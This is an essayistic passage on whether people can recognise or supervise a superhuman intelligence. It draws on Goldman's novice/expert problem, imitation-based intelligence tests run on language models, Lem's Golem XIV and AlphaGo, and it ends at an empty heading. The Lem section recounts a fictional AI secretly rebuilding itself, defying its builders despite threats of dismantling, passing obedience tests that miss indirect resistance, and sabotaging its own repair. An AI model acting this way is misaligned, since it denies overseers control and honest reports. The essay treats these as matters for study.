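# Whether people can recognise an intelligence far greater than their own, and what happens when they debate it

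## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

People often have to judge someone who knows more than they do. Patients choose between doctors, and juries hear expert witnesses contradict each other about matters no juror has studied. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, nearly always with human experts in mind. It now arises with computer programs too. Some of them outperform every living person at certain tasks, and the people who build and use them still have to decide when to believe them.

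A system is *superhuman* at a task when it does that task better than the best people do. The task must be specified, because a program can be superhuman at chess and hopeless at medicine. Even then, the word can mislead. John Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a chess computer that could beat a world champion and lose to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. The *judge* is the person or weaker AI that must evaluate the system, and the *capability gap* is how far the system exceeds its judge at the task. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The best-known depiction of a very wide gap is fictional. Stanisław Lem's GOLEM XIV is a computer that humbles the scholars who argue with it.

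### Three things "recognise" can mean

Whether people can recognise a greater intelligence depends on which of three abilities is meant. *Ranking* is telling which of two minds is more capable, and a judge may be able to do this without following the reasoning of either. *Checking* is establishing that a particular answer is right, and a judge may be able to check an answer they could not have produced. *Understanding* is grasping why the answer is right, well enough to apply the reason to other problems.

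Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. He was sure he could do it by trying divisors up to the square root, about 90, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He went back to dividing too late and missed the problem. The answer is 83 × 97. Anyone who can multiply can check that in a minute, while a contestant who tries the prime numbers in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83.

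The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits into factors, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who sees this can factor 2,491 almost at once, as 50² − 3², or 47 × 53. They can also see the trick's limits. Every odd number that isn't prime is a difference of two squares, but the squares are easy to spot only when the two factors are close together. Someone who only multiplied 83 by 97 has checked the answer without learning any of this. A spectator who cannot multiply could still rank the contestants from the results sheet, but would be relying on the organisers to have checked the answers.

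In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons remarked that multiplying numbers is much easier than factoring the result. He published the number 8,616,460,799 and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers produced it. *Jevons' Number*, a University of Maryland lecture on the episode, points out that factoring it is now easy. Jevons was wrong about how hard it would remain to find the factors, but right that checking them is easy. Pomerance notes that because anyone can test a factor once a method produces it, mathematicians can use methods that nobody has proved will work. For the same reason, they don't need to trust whoever or whatever supplied the answer.

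Only some answers are easier to check than to produce. A computer can test each step of a proof written out in enough detail, but a recommendation to operate on a patient can't be checked that way, at least before the operation. A weaker version of this asymmetry may hold more widely. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) allows that choosing between two competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the two sides agree about. He makes this point in a footnote, and in the rest of the paper he warns against relying on it.

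### The doctor and the pretender

In Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927, Socrates and Critias examine the idea that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what people know and do not know. They had hoped it would let rulers give every job in the city to people who knew how to do it. Socrates then asks how someone with only this science could tell a doctor from a man who pretends to be one.

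Talking about knowledge in general will not help, because a doctor's knowledge is about health and disease. The examiner has to find out whether what the doctor says when treating the sick is true and whether what the doctor does is right. Nobody can judge either without medical knowledge, so only another doctor can carry out the examination. Socrates concludes that someone who has only the science of science "will only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

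This argument is strong when applied to checking. If the only way to verify a treatment is to reason about it medically, a layperson cannot verify it. The argument extends to ranking doctors only if the sole way to compare them is to examine the content of what they say and do. Patients with no medical knowledge can notice that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. They may be misled, since some people recover anyway and some doctors take harder cases, but those are problems of counting and comparison that can be solved without becoming a doctor.

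### Goldman's novice and two experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a harder version of Plato's question. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert, and has no opinions in the field solid enough to judge them by. A scientist assessing a colleague is better placed, because she can compare the colleague's views with her own. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this went too far, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones.

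Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by qualified people (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about human experts. When the expert is a system that no person can match, some of the five remain much more useful than others.

Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from experts' arguments. The first is to follow the premises, see that they support the conclusion, and so become justified in believing it. When the expert is far more capable than the novice, this works only if the argument breaks into steps small enough for the novice to check. The second is to watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other offers, and the other never rebuts anything in return, the novice may infer that the first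 knows more. Goldman regards this as a real but delicate indicator, since coaching and polish can produce the same appearance. Levy is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

The indicator is less reliable with AI, because a system may be better than its judge at persuasion as well as at the subject. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that as systems grow more persuasive, people more easily mistake fluency for reliability. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a visible chain of reasoning itself encourages people to see a chatbot as their superior and defer to it. Winning an argument against a human is therefore weak evidence that the system is right. Winning against an equally skilled system might be better evidence,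 and is closer to the situation Goldman described.

**Agreement.** Numbers impress people, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when they should. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which turns an even chance into 80%. A second expert with the same record, who reached the view independently, multiplies the odds by four again and takes the claim to about 94%. In general the second endorsement multiplies the odds by

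P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false).

A guru's blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether a claim is true or false. Both probabilities are therefore 1, their ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement does not change the odds that the claim is true. The same holds for someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if she is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false.

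If no human is the system's equal, the agreeing experts have to be other AI systems. Copies of a single model are very much like a guru's followers, and different models that learned from much the same text may also share each other's mistakes. Agreement among these systems is evidence only to the extent that the judge has reason to think one would have caught another's error. Levy doubts that novices can assess this even for human scientists, since how far a biologist ought to rely on evolutionary theorists is itself a question for specialists.

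**Appraisals and credentials** lose the most value as evidence. Goldman treats them as another kind of agreement, in which the certifying body attests that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Human examiners can attest to this only up to their own level. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, lists critical review by human peers becoming obsolete among the dangers of more autonomous AI. A test score also depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the test. Burden notes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but both may be poor if the questions were trivially easy, and two systems that score 99% may differ in ways the test cannot measure. Credentials can therefore still establish a minimum level for a system's ability, but not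 how far the system exceeds it.

A novice can assess an expert's **interests and biases** without understanding the expert's field. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows no oncology can take that difference into account. The commercial interests of an AI company are just as visible, but funding statements don't disclose the tendencies a system acquires in training, and a more capable system could presumably hide them better. Benjamin Lange observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures on human experts, which may reduce conflicts of interest. Novices would still need to look for other biases.

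**Track record** is, for Goldman, perhaps the novice's best evidence, and it holds up better than the other four kinds when the expert is far abler than the novice. Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers may still be able to judge past ones, because a statement can be out of a novice's reach at one time and within it at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which only an astronomer could assess today but anyone in the street could check on the day. A person who keeps making such statements early and turning out to be right must have some source of knowledge that the rest of us lack. Lucky guessing becomes implausible when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine out of tens of thousands. The novice only has to check the outcome, however much abler the expert is.

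Judging a system by its track record works only when the judge can check the outcomes. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. On larger questions, such as whether pandemic lockdowns did more good than harm, experts disagree about what counts as success. A good record on one kind of question is also a reason to trust the system on another only if whatever made it succeed on the first applies to the second, and a judge far less capable than the system may not know what that was.

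Levy objects to the whole list because using any of the five well takes the expertise the novice lacks. He says people do use them, but mostly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. This is persuasive for disputes such as the one over climate change, where one side has worked hard to make its experts look respectable, but less so for a developer testing an AI system. Unlike Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to collect a witness's record, a developer can put thousands of questions to a system, pick questions whose answers will later become clear, and ask the same thing twice.

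### Ranking by imitation

Judging people by their track records requires an *answer key*, a list of correct answers. In *What is Intelligence?*, the MIT computer scientist Dan Mitropolsky (2026) proposed a way to rank two minds without an answer key. His method generalises the Turing Test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a person.

An instance of agent B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another B or an agent A instructed to imitate B. A is at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if B guesses its partner's identity correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. A is strictly more intelligent if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not.

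A test in which A tries to pass for B, with B as the judge, rests on the idea that if A succeeds, it can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can notice. That limit matters a good deal when the judge is a person. Passing can show that a system is at least the person's equal, but showing that it is strictly more capable requires the reverse test, in which the person tries to pass for the system and the system catches them. The more capable party is then the judge. Neither test measures the size of the gap. Failure can also mean very little. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) gives the example of a B that asks its partner for a password known only to other Bs, and so catches every impostor, however intelligent.

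A ranking should also be *transitive*, meaning that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. But even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because the judge changes. B has failed to catch A, and C has failed to catch B, but C has never questioned A and may ask things that B would not think to ask.

Mitropolsky's proof avoids this problem by restricting the agents. When they act as judges, they must sometimes ask their partner to imitate another agent. When they receive such a request, they must respond the same way regardless of the earlier conversation. The judge may also consult a fresh copy of itself. B, while testing A, will therefore sometimes ask A to imitate C. A's imitation of C must look the same to B as B's own, or B would catch A. It must also look the same to C, because B could have a copy of itself imitate C, show C both conversations and notice any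 difference in C's reaction. Since C cannot tell B's imitation from a real C, it cannot tell A's from a real C either. Mitropolsky admits that the proof needs agents that actually take these steps reasonably often.

In the later paper's bound on how well A fools C, the margin by which A fooled B is multiplied by ten if B tries the nested imitation only one time in ten. Mitropolsky and his co-authors do not claim that present language models meet the conditions. In 2,160 trials with nine models available in April 2026, the relation was transitive in just under 60% of cases at the strictest threshold. Even so, the models' average scores ranked them in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks do.

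It is less clear how much of that order reflects intelligence, because the judges evidently relied a good deal on mannerisms. GPT-5.4 recognised a genuine copy of itself in only 7 of 39 trials. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the smaller model Qwen3 32B imitating it in 24 of 25 trials, but in only 7 of 25 once its instructions ruled out questions about identity and style.

Mitropolsky and colleagues also had a fixed model judge imitations of other models, and the results for weak judges are the most relevant to human judges. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the models separated into levels even under a generous margin. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3 32B as judge, no order emerged at any margin above zero. Longer conversations helped only strong judges. Claude's success against Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40% after one exchange to 90% after three or more, while the small model Ministral 8B was still fooled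 however long the conversation lasted. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a judge too far below the other models in ability cannot rank them by conversation alone.

### What a supervisor needs

People who supervise AI need to rank abilities to choose between systems and to know when a system's judgement has become better than their own. Some philosophers hold that a person who knows that a system reliably outperforms them should replace their own reasons with its verdict, since mixing the two only lowers accuracy. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism and rejects it, partly because AI systems don't show the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is going wrong. He would defer by default, unless the question is outside the domain where the system has been reliable, the system shows recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the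 user has evidence the system probably missed. The last two safeguards weaken as the gap in ability grows, because the only comparable authority may be another AI, and a more capable system will seldom have missed what its user knows.

A supervisor needs to check individual answers, because a system that is right 99% of the time is still sometimes wrong, and a ranking does not show which answers are wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly requires, besides competence, a detectable sign that helps a user decide whether to rely on an output. Checking matters even more during training, because people who reward a system for answers that pass their checks also reward any wrong answers that get through.

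Understanding matters for the cases nobody has checked. Someone who knows why 8,051 was easy to factor can predict which other numbers will be hard to factor the same way, and a supervisor who knows why a system's plan worked can say something about whether it will work again under different conditions. Understanding takes the most work of the three, and a supervisor can often do without it where checks are easy and mistakes are reversible. When nobody can check a decision beforehand or undo it afterwards, a supervisor without understanding has only the system's record on other questions to go on.

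## Lem's GOLEM XIV and the scholars who argued with it

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish author of *Solaris*, published parts of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. In English it comes at the end of *Imaginary Magnitude*, his collection of introductions to books that don't exist. Lem presents it as a university press volume from 2047, with a foreword, an introduction, instructions for visitors, two lectures by the computer GOLEM and an afterword. No narrator settles which contributor is right, so readers have to judge GOLEM from the accounts of people who had trouble judging it themselves.

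In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on computers meant to command its armed forces. As the models become more capable, they lose interest in war. GOLEM XIV tells a meeting of military experts that it doesn't care about the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and it refuses to change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. The builders' last hope, a more powerful machine called Honest Annie, stops answering questions. The Pentagon eventually lends both machines to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where GOLEM speaks to invited scholars for about six years and then falls silent overnight.

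### Three witnesses

Irving Creve, who wrote the foreword, belonged to the MIT team that talked with GOLEM. He admires it and says he owes it some of the brightest moments of his life. He also assures readers that humanity is in no danger from machines like it, because GOLEM shares almost none of the motives behind human action and so has no interest in power.

Thomas Fuller, a retired general, wrote the introduction. He announces that he speaks for the Pentagon and will defame GOLEM. His main charge is that GOLEM, a machine that others had built, began rebuilding itself and told nobody. When a congressional committee asked about this, GOLEM replied that Daedalus had not told Minos everything about feathers and wax either. Creve leaves this out of his foreword. He told Fuller privately that trying to make GOLEM a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than anything GOLEM did to escape.

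Richard Popp, Creve's friend and colleague, wrote the afterword twenty years after the foreword, when Creve was dead. He shares Creve's admiration but not his sense of reassurance. He thinks Honest Annie regarded people much as people regard flies, and might have dealt with them the same way if they had kept bothering her.

It would be a mistake here to choose between these witnesses by their interests. Fuller's institution paid for an expensive failure, and colleagues called Creve and Popp's group "GOLEM's court", but Fuller, though hostile, supplies the fact that matters most for trusting the machine. He also cites the committee's minutes by volume, page and line, so nobody has to take his word for it.

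### The tests the builders trusted

The builders worried about losing control. They put obedience into the machines as something like an instinct, because people can change their opinions more easily than their urges. Professor Eldon Patch then argued that a sufficiently capable computer could question every principle its makers had given it, and would resist indirectly if it couldn't resist directly. The government ridiculed Patch and pointed to its test results. In 2019 a computer of supposedly unimpeachable morals, ETHOR BIS, withstood "tests of subversive derailment", and the first GOLEM went into service the following year without protest.

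These results did not answer Patch's argument, because a machine that resisted its makers only indirectly would presumably have passed the tests too. The tests also covered earlier, weaker machines, and GOLEM XIV changed itself after its builders had finished with it.

The measures of ability were no better. The specification for the ultimate strategist called for an intelligence of "450–500 centiles", but a centile gives the percentage of people who score lower, so it cannot exceed 100. The builders had specified a superhuman mind on a scale that stops at the best human, though Lem may have intended this as a joke. They learned more from competition, when GOLEM VI beat an imaginary enemy commanded by the finest West Point graduates. The win was good evidence that GOLEM VI was the better strategist, but it did not indicate that a later model would refuse to be one.

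### In the lecture room

During its first months at MIT, GOLEM "dismantled" well-known authorities in public by asking them leading questions, as Socrates did. Then it stopped, and Creve doesn't know why. The book is famous for these debates, but Lem doesn't stage any of them. Creve reports them in one sentence, without naming a scholar, a subject or a question. In a Socratic exchange, the weaker party has to accept each step before the next one, and can in principle catch a bad step. Readers can't examine the steps here, so they know only that the scholars lost, which doesn't show that the scholars were wrong.

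GOLEM also had much control over who examined it. The moderator submitted a guest list, and GOLEM admitted some people only if they promised to keep silent. At first it seemed to discriminate against humanists. Later its hosts could find no pattern, and GOLEM refused to explain. According to Creve, newcomers could speak at their first session only if GOLEM addressed them, a custom the staff called "seasoning". In their own rules, which also appear separately as Lem.pl's *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)*, the staff call the initial silence a suggestion that visitors ignore at their own risk. Creve denies that any of this was slavish. These practices may well have spared people embarrassment, but they also meant the audience increasingly consisted of people who had learned to behave as GOLEM liked.

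The same rules include advice to visitors to write down their remarks as precisely as possible, because GOLEM either points out the error in an illogical remark or ignores it. A visitor can check a correction, because people can usually see a slip in logic once it is pointed out. Silence is much harder to interpret, because GOLEM sometimes ignored questions for no apparent reason, so a visitor who got no answer had not necessarily said something foolish.

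In the early days GOLEM's remarks would regularly and suddenly become too difficult for its audience to follow, which the staff called its "disappearance" or "escape". Regular visitors came to feel that it moved nearer and further away. One professor suggested that when it answered mechanically, they faced the Alps instead of the Himalayas. Creve says they sensed this by pure intuition. They may have been right, but their failure to follow GOLEM showed only the limit of their own comprehension, since they couldn't have followed nonsense either. The better evidence was that GOLEM could make sense again afterwards, which gave them reason to think that the same mind had been at work in between.

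One dial above the moderator's seat showed how much power GOLEM was using, and another showed how much of the machine was taking part in the session, typically between a hundredth and a tenth. A third showed its work for other groups, since GOLEM had 90 outlets and could serve many at once. The staff warned visitors not to make too much of the dials. GOLEM might be drawing a lot of power because it was busy with a problem of its own, and a remark made at minimal power could be as good as any other. The dials measured physical processes, and nobody at MIT knew how to infer the quality of a thought from those.

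### What an outsider could check

Two of the abilities Creve describes should have left evidence that ordinary people could assess. GOLEM occasionally built a model of the person it was talking to and predicted, well in advance, what they would think and say. That person can judge such a prediction better than anyone, however little they know about GOLEM. The predictions could easily have been sealed in an envelope before the conversation, so that hearing them could not influence the result. Creve describes how paralysing the experience was but gives no example of a prediction and doesn't say how often GOLEM was right. Even accurate predictions would have shown only that GOLEM understood people, not that it was right about the universe.

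GOLEM also predicted which unknown young scientists would achieve something, and in what field. It told T. Vroedel, a 22-year-old doctoral candidate, "You will become a computer", which apparently meant he would become somebody. Elsewhere in the collection, a mock encyclopaedia of the future calls Vroedel one of the greatest living mathematicians and cites his 2075 book. The book is about a paradox that GOLEM discovered, which is a paradox only to humans.

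This is a track record, but a weak one. Creve mentions several successes and no failures, and doesn't say whether anybody kept count. GOLEM also chose the field, and a student sent into a subject by the most famous mind on Earth may get attention and funding that other students don't.

Readers can also check some of the claims in the lectures. In the first, GOLEM argues that evolution does not make progress. Organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, it says, and natural selection depends only on whether they do. A large body can therefore be badly designed, as long as it survives to reproduce. Algae live directly on sunlight, whereas an eagle lives on mice, which live on plants. GOLEM considers the eagle, the later design, to be worse, and thinks people have mistaken growing complexity for improvement.

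GOLEM tells its listeners to build a model and check this for themselves. A biologist could follow the argument and dispute it, for instance by asking why the use of energy should be the standard. GOLEM says that it judges evolution only by evolution's own best inventions, but GOLEM itself decided that photosynthesis was the best. When the lecture turns to the future of humanity, GOLEM explains that it couldn't fit the proofs into human language and has therefore simply asserted its conclusions, so listeners can no longer check the argument and have only its authority to go by.

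One of GOLEM's arguments bears on whether people can recognise a greater intelligence, but it contains a mistake. GOLEM claims that only a higher intelligence can see the limits of a lower one's thinking. It compares people to travellers who can circle the globe forever without meeting an edge, and says that only an observer off the surface could discover that the globe is finite.

The geometry is wrong, because a surveyor can discover that the ground curves without leaving it. Suppose the surveyor walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns through a right angle, follows the equator a quarter of the way round the world, then turns through another right angle and walks back to the pole. The two paths also meet at a right angle at the pole, so the triangle's angles add up to 270°, while those of a flat triangle add up to 180°. The surveyor can then work out the size of the globe from the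 triangle's angles and area. People may be able to find the limits of their own judgement in a similar way, by keeping count of how often they were confident and wrong.

Lem records no objection from the audience. GOLEM calls the comparison a rough image, so it may have been simplifying for its listeners. In the same lecture it repeats the exaggeration that Eskimos have a thousand words for snow and ice. A listener who noticed these slips could not have told from the lecture whether GOLEM was careless, mistaken or simplifying for the audience.

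### Honest Annie's silence

Honest Annie received nine months of the usual education and then stopped responding. Her builders called her a disappointment, and the authorities planned an FBI inquiry because they suspected sabotage. Some of the MIT researchers later believed that humans, GOLEM and Annie were at three ascending levels of intellect. On that view, she had gone silent because she had outgrown conversation, though Creve would not commit himself to it.

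The builders' reaction was reasonable because, given what they knew, a fault was much more likely to explain the silence. A broken machine and one that had outgrown its makers would both fail to answer, so the builders could only go by their experience of earlier models. Two of those had developed what engineers called machine neurosis, and the factory had rejected GOLEM XIII for a schizophrenic defect.

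Popp's evidence for Annie's superiority is a series of failed attacks. A group calling itself the Humanity Salvation Squad, or Hussites, tried several times to blow up both machines. First the brakes jammed on the truck carrying their dynamite, and then a radio transmitter failed. Two members came down with meningitis, others were caught in a fire, and finally four died when the explosives went off during loading. A physicist in the group noticed that the accidents were getting more serious and farther from MIT, and he took this as proof that something was fighting back.

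Popp agrees and attributes the accidents to Annie, because he thinks GOLEM would have concealed its involvement better. He admits that his whole argument is circumstantial. A run of escalating accidents among amateurs handling dynamite isn't very surprising, though the pattern on the map is harder to dismiss. The electricity meters are stronger evidence that Annie had unusual abilities, since she normally generated her own power.

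GOLEM was hardly better placed to judge Annie. It tried several times to communicate with her and was disappointed. In its last lecture it says that when the difference in ability becomes very large, the stronger party can no longer explain anything that matters to it and is inclined to say nothing. It adds that it has itself waited in vain for enlightenment. Although GOLEM was superhuman, it had the same difficulty with Annie that scholars had with GOLEM.

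### The last lecture

GOLEM gave its last lecture a few hours before it fell silent. It described a ladder of possible minds, with humanity at the bottom and itself only a little higher, separated from the levels above by irreversible transitions. It called the study of this ladder toposophy. It also said it did not love people and did not want to, because love is one of the ways evolution controls living things.

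Critics said the lecture showed poor construction, weak scholarship and ill will. A popular theory was that GOLEM's growing power had shortened its life, that it was already decaying when it spoke, and that toposophy was paranoid raving. More careful critics later found the attack on love irrational and the argument about intelligence in the universe incoherent. They also objected that the lecture spent too long on trifles at the beginning and then rushed, giving one sentence each to subjects that needed full treatment.

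Other people had already concluded that no such mind existed. GOLEM mentions scholars who believed that MIT's computer scientists secretly wrote and programmed the lectures. It declined to perform miracles to convince them, because they could explain those away too.

Popp concedes that the complaints are fair if one takes the lecture by itself, but he thinks they fail once one knows what came before and after. GOLEM addressed part of the lecture to Creve alone, continuing an argument about the nature of the world that the two had been having at night. It spoke against love because it was turning down an attachment it could not return. The whole lecture was a farewell, and Popp thinks GOLEM composed it partly as a joke.

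This defence could excuse almost any bad lecture, because a critic who grants that the speaker had a private purpose can treat every fault as deliberate. Popp's evidence for the purpose is also mostly private. The only record of the nightly conversations is fragments that he noted down from memory, and he says he can't put the most important part of his knowledge of GOLEM into words. He also admits that he and Creve thought of themselves as the elect and felt abandoned when GOLEM left, so they had strong reasons to prefer the view that it had said farewell rather than broken down.

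He has better evidence from the electricity meters. At 2:10 in the morning after the lecture, consumption rose in both machines' buildings. GOLEM drew 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes, while Annie's consumption was 40% above normal, and then both stopped. One colleague calculated that they had used the same amount of electricity.

GOLEM and Annie, a machine of quite different construction, stopped on the same night, which would be a strange coincidence if GOLEM had merely worn out. The lecture had also mentioned an approaching departure and said that GOLEM's "cousin" was preparing for further journeys. When specialists examined the machinery a month later, they found a worn-out contact and traces of radioactivity, which might suggest deterioration, but most of them thought that GOLEM and Annie had caused the damage deliberately to prevent repairs. The case for a planned exit is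 therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that the lecture made sense, since a failing mind can plan too.

The audience probably couldn't have told from the lecture whether GOLEM was advancing beyond them or deteriorating, because both would have produced passages that nobody could follow. Easy questions would have given them a better chance. A deteriorating mind should start to get wrong some of the things it used to get right, including things its listeners can check, while one that has advanced should still be able to do them. GOLEM was working with groups of specialists through its other outlets. Their results from the weeks before the lecture would have been better evidence than any interpretation of its style, but Popp doesn't mention anyone checking them.

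Such a test has weaknesses. GOLEM often answered mechanically when bored, so a few careless mistakes might have meant only that it no longer cared. It had also hidden one transformation from its builders and could perhaps have hidden a decline. Still, a long run of easy questions would have tested both theories to some extent, whereas the critics and Popp could go on explaining the same lecture indefinitely.

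### Advice without understanding

In its first lecture, GOLEM offers humanity a choice. People can keep their nature and accept what higher minds give them, or they can give up their nature and become higher minds themselves. If they keep their nature, GOLEM says, they will benefit from knowledge they can't understand and will permanently remain wards of the higher minds.

Lem had already written about such machines in *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 treatise on the future of technology. Its chapter on what he called intelectronics has headings including "The Intelligence Amplifier", "The Black Box" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy", a coinage for rule by electronic machines. Engineers call a device a black box when they know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. People who get advice from a black box can judge the advice only by its results. They can do that with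 small matters they can try again, but if the advice concerns how to run a society, they would have to live with the results first, and they would never see what would have happened otherwise.

GOLEM's choice leaves out the possibility that people could check an answer without understanding how it was reached. If a machine factors a number, someone who confirms the answer by multiplying the factors is hardly the machine's ward. Popp makes a similar omission when he says that knowledge that arrives too early is worthless because its recipients notice only that it conflicts with what they already believe. He says medieval alchemists could have built nothing with quantum mechanics. That is probably true of the theory, but an alchemist could still have followed a recipe for a new alloy and tested whether the metal was harder. GOLEM's wards would be helpless where they could test neither the reasoning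 nor the result.

Long explanations don't necessarily solve this. Lem's mock encyclopaedia quotes a sentence in GOLEM's preferred language and estimates that saying it in a human language would take 135 years, give or take four. The sentence could in principle be translated, but no one would live to hear the end, so people could learn its consequences only with the help of other computers, and would then have to decide whether to trust them.

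### How much of GOLEM is Lem

GOLEM's opinions are less alien than its manner. In a comment on Lem.pl, Lem says that its views about the accidental origin of humanity are largely his own, stated with more emphasis and pathos. He also claims as his own the idea that organisms serve the genetic code, which he says he published three years before Richard Dawkins wrote about selfish genes. He compares the book to a projector that magnifies his views. But he rejects GOLEM's view that human emotion and the principles of the Gospels are superfluous, and he says nobody could seriously propose that people stop being human.

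GOLEM's first lecture covers the same subject as "A Lampoon of Evolution", the last chapter of Lem's 1964 treatise. Popp reports that people objected to the lecture as a lampoon upon evolution. The scholars in the story therefore receive as a revelation from a higher mind an argument that had been available for years in a book by a human. Readers who find the argument more impressive when it comes from GOLEM are responding to the speaker.

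Scholars have read the book as a picture of the singularity, the point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes impossible to predict. *Reason Liberated. "Golem XIV" as an Example of Singularity* reads it this way, but adds that Lem was far from imagining computers as omnipotent. GOLEM would agree, since it compares itself to Gulliver, a mediocre man who happened to land among very small people.

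### The limits of an invented superior mind

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge is credited with the remark that an author cannot write a character smarter than the author. Lem knew this problem, and in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, his interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986), he called the geniuses in his fiction "half-illusions". One of them, Hogarth in *His Master's Voice*, is a famous mathematician. Lem pointed out that he never quotes Hogarth's mathematics in the novel, and he described such achievements as theatrical props.

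*Golem XIV* has plenty of these props. Creve says that most of GOLEM's remarks are unsuitable for publication, because no living person would understand them or because they require too much specialist knowledge. The Socratic debates took place before the book begins, and GOLEM never answers the list of yes-or-no questions about the world that Creve prepared for it. When GOLEM does speak at length, it apologises for having to simplify. All this is plausible for a much greater mind, but an author would also need to arrange it to write about one.

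Lem could spend weeks on a speech that GOLEM composes in seconds, and he could draw on whatever he had read. This makes GOLEM seem quicker and better informed than Lem, but it doesn't give GOLEM ideas that Lem couldn't have. The book is therefore no evidence about what people would make of a real superhuman mind. It is more reliable about the audience, because Lem could imagine people who flatter a machine, resent it or see meaning in its silences without being more intelligent than he was.

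The same limitation affects the evidence in the story that would be most convincing in real life. A real computer that picked out an unknown student who later became a great mathematician would have done something difficult, at least if it did so repeatedly, but Lem only had to write that the student, Vroedel, became famous.

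## Chess and Go: recognising strength by results

Board games provide real evidence of a kind that Lem had to invent. The rules determine who wins, so a spectator who can't follow the play can still tell who won. Programs have also played the best human players often enough to establish a track record.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. One commentator called the move very strange, and another said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, as Bailey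 recounts in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017).

According to Google, AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure came from a part of the program that had learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so it measured how rare the move was, not how good. A beginner choosing at random among the 325 or so empty points would have played it about 30 times as often, which means people had learned to avoid the move rather than simply overlooked it. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search through possible continuations favoured it.

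Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, was puzzled by the move for about ten seconds, then saw how the stone worked with the black stones already on the board. He seems to have understood the move roughly three hours before AlphaGo won the game. But he was not a neutral judge, because he had lost all five of his games to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015 and had then become an adviser to the team that built it.

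Most people knew the result when they judged AlphaGo's play. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about move 37* argues that nobody had a clear definition of creativity to measure AlphaGo against, and that once Lee had lost, people defined the word to fit whatever AlphaGo had done.

The other famous move of the match supports this suspicion. Lee won only the fourth game, with a move 78 that people called brilliant. The American professional Michael Redmond reviewed the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work but had somehow provoked a fatal mistake by AlphaGo, as Garlock reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016). If Redmond was right, people had admired a flawed move because Lee won the game. One win is poor evidence of how good any single move was but better evidence of how strong the player is, and AlphaGo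 won the match 4–1.

Judging AlphaGo by its moves had also misled professionals before the match. An expert quoted in Scientific American on the Fan Hui games said that other programs would play sensibly and then suddenly stop making sense, but that in these games "you couldn't tell which was which". Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* says the result caused so little alarm partly because AlphaGo played familiar openings and cautious shapes and made visible mistakes. The professionals may have judged that version correctly, but DeepMind retrained the program to a much higher level before it played Lee.

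### Predicting the winner without the moves

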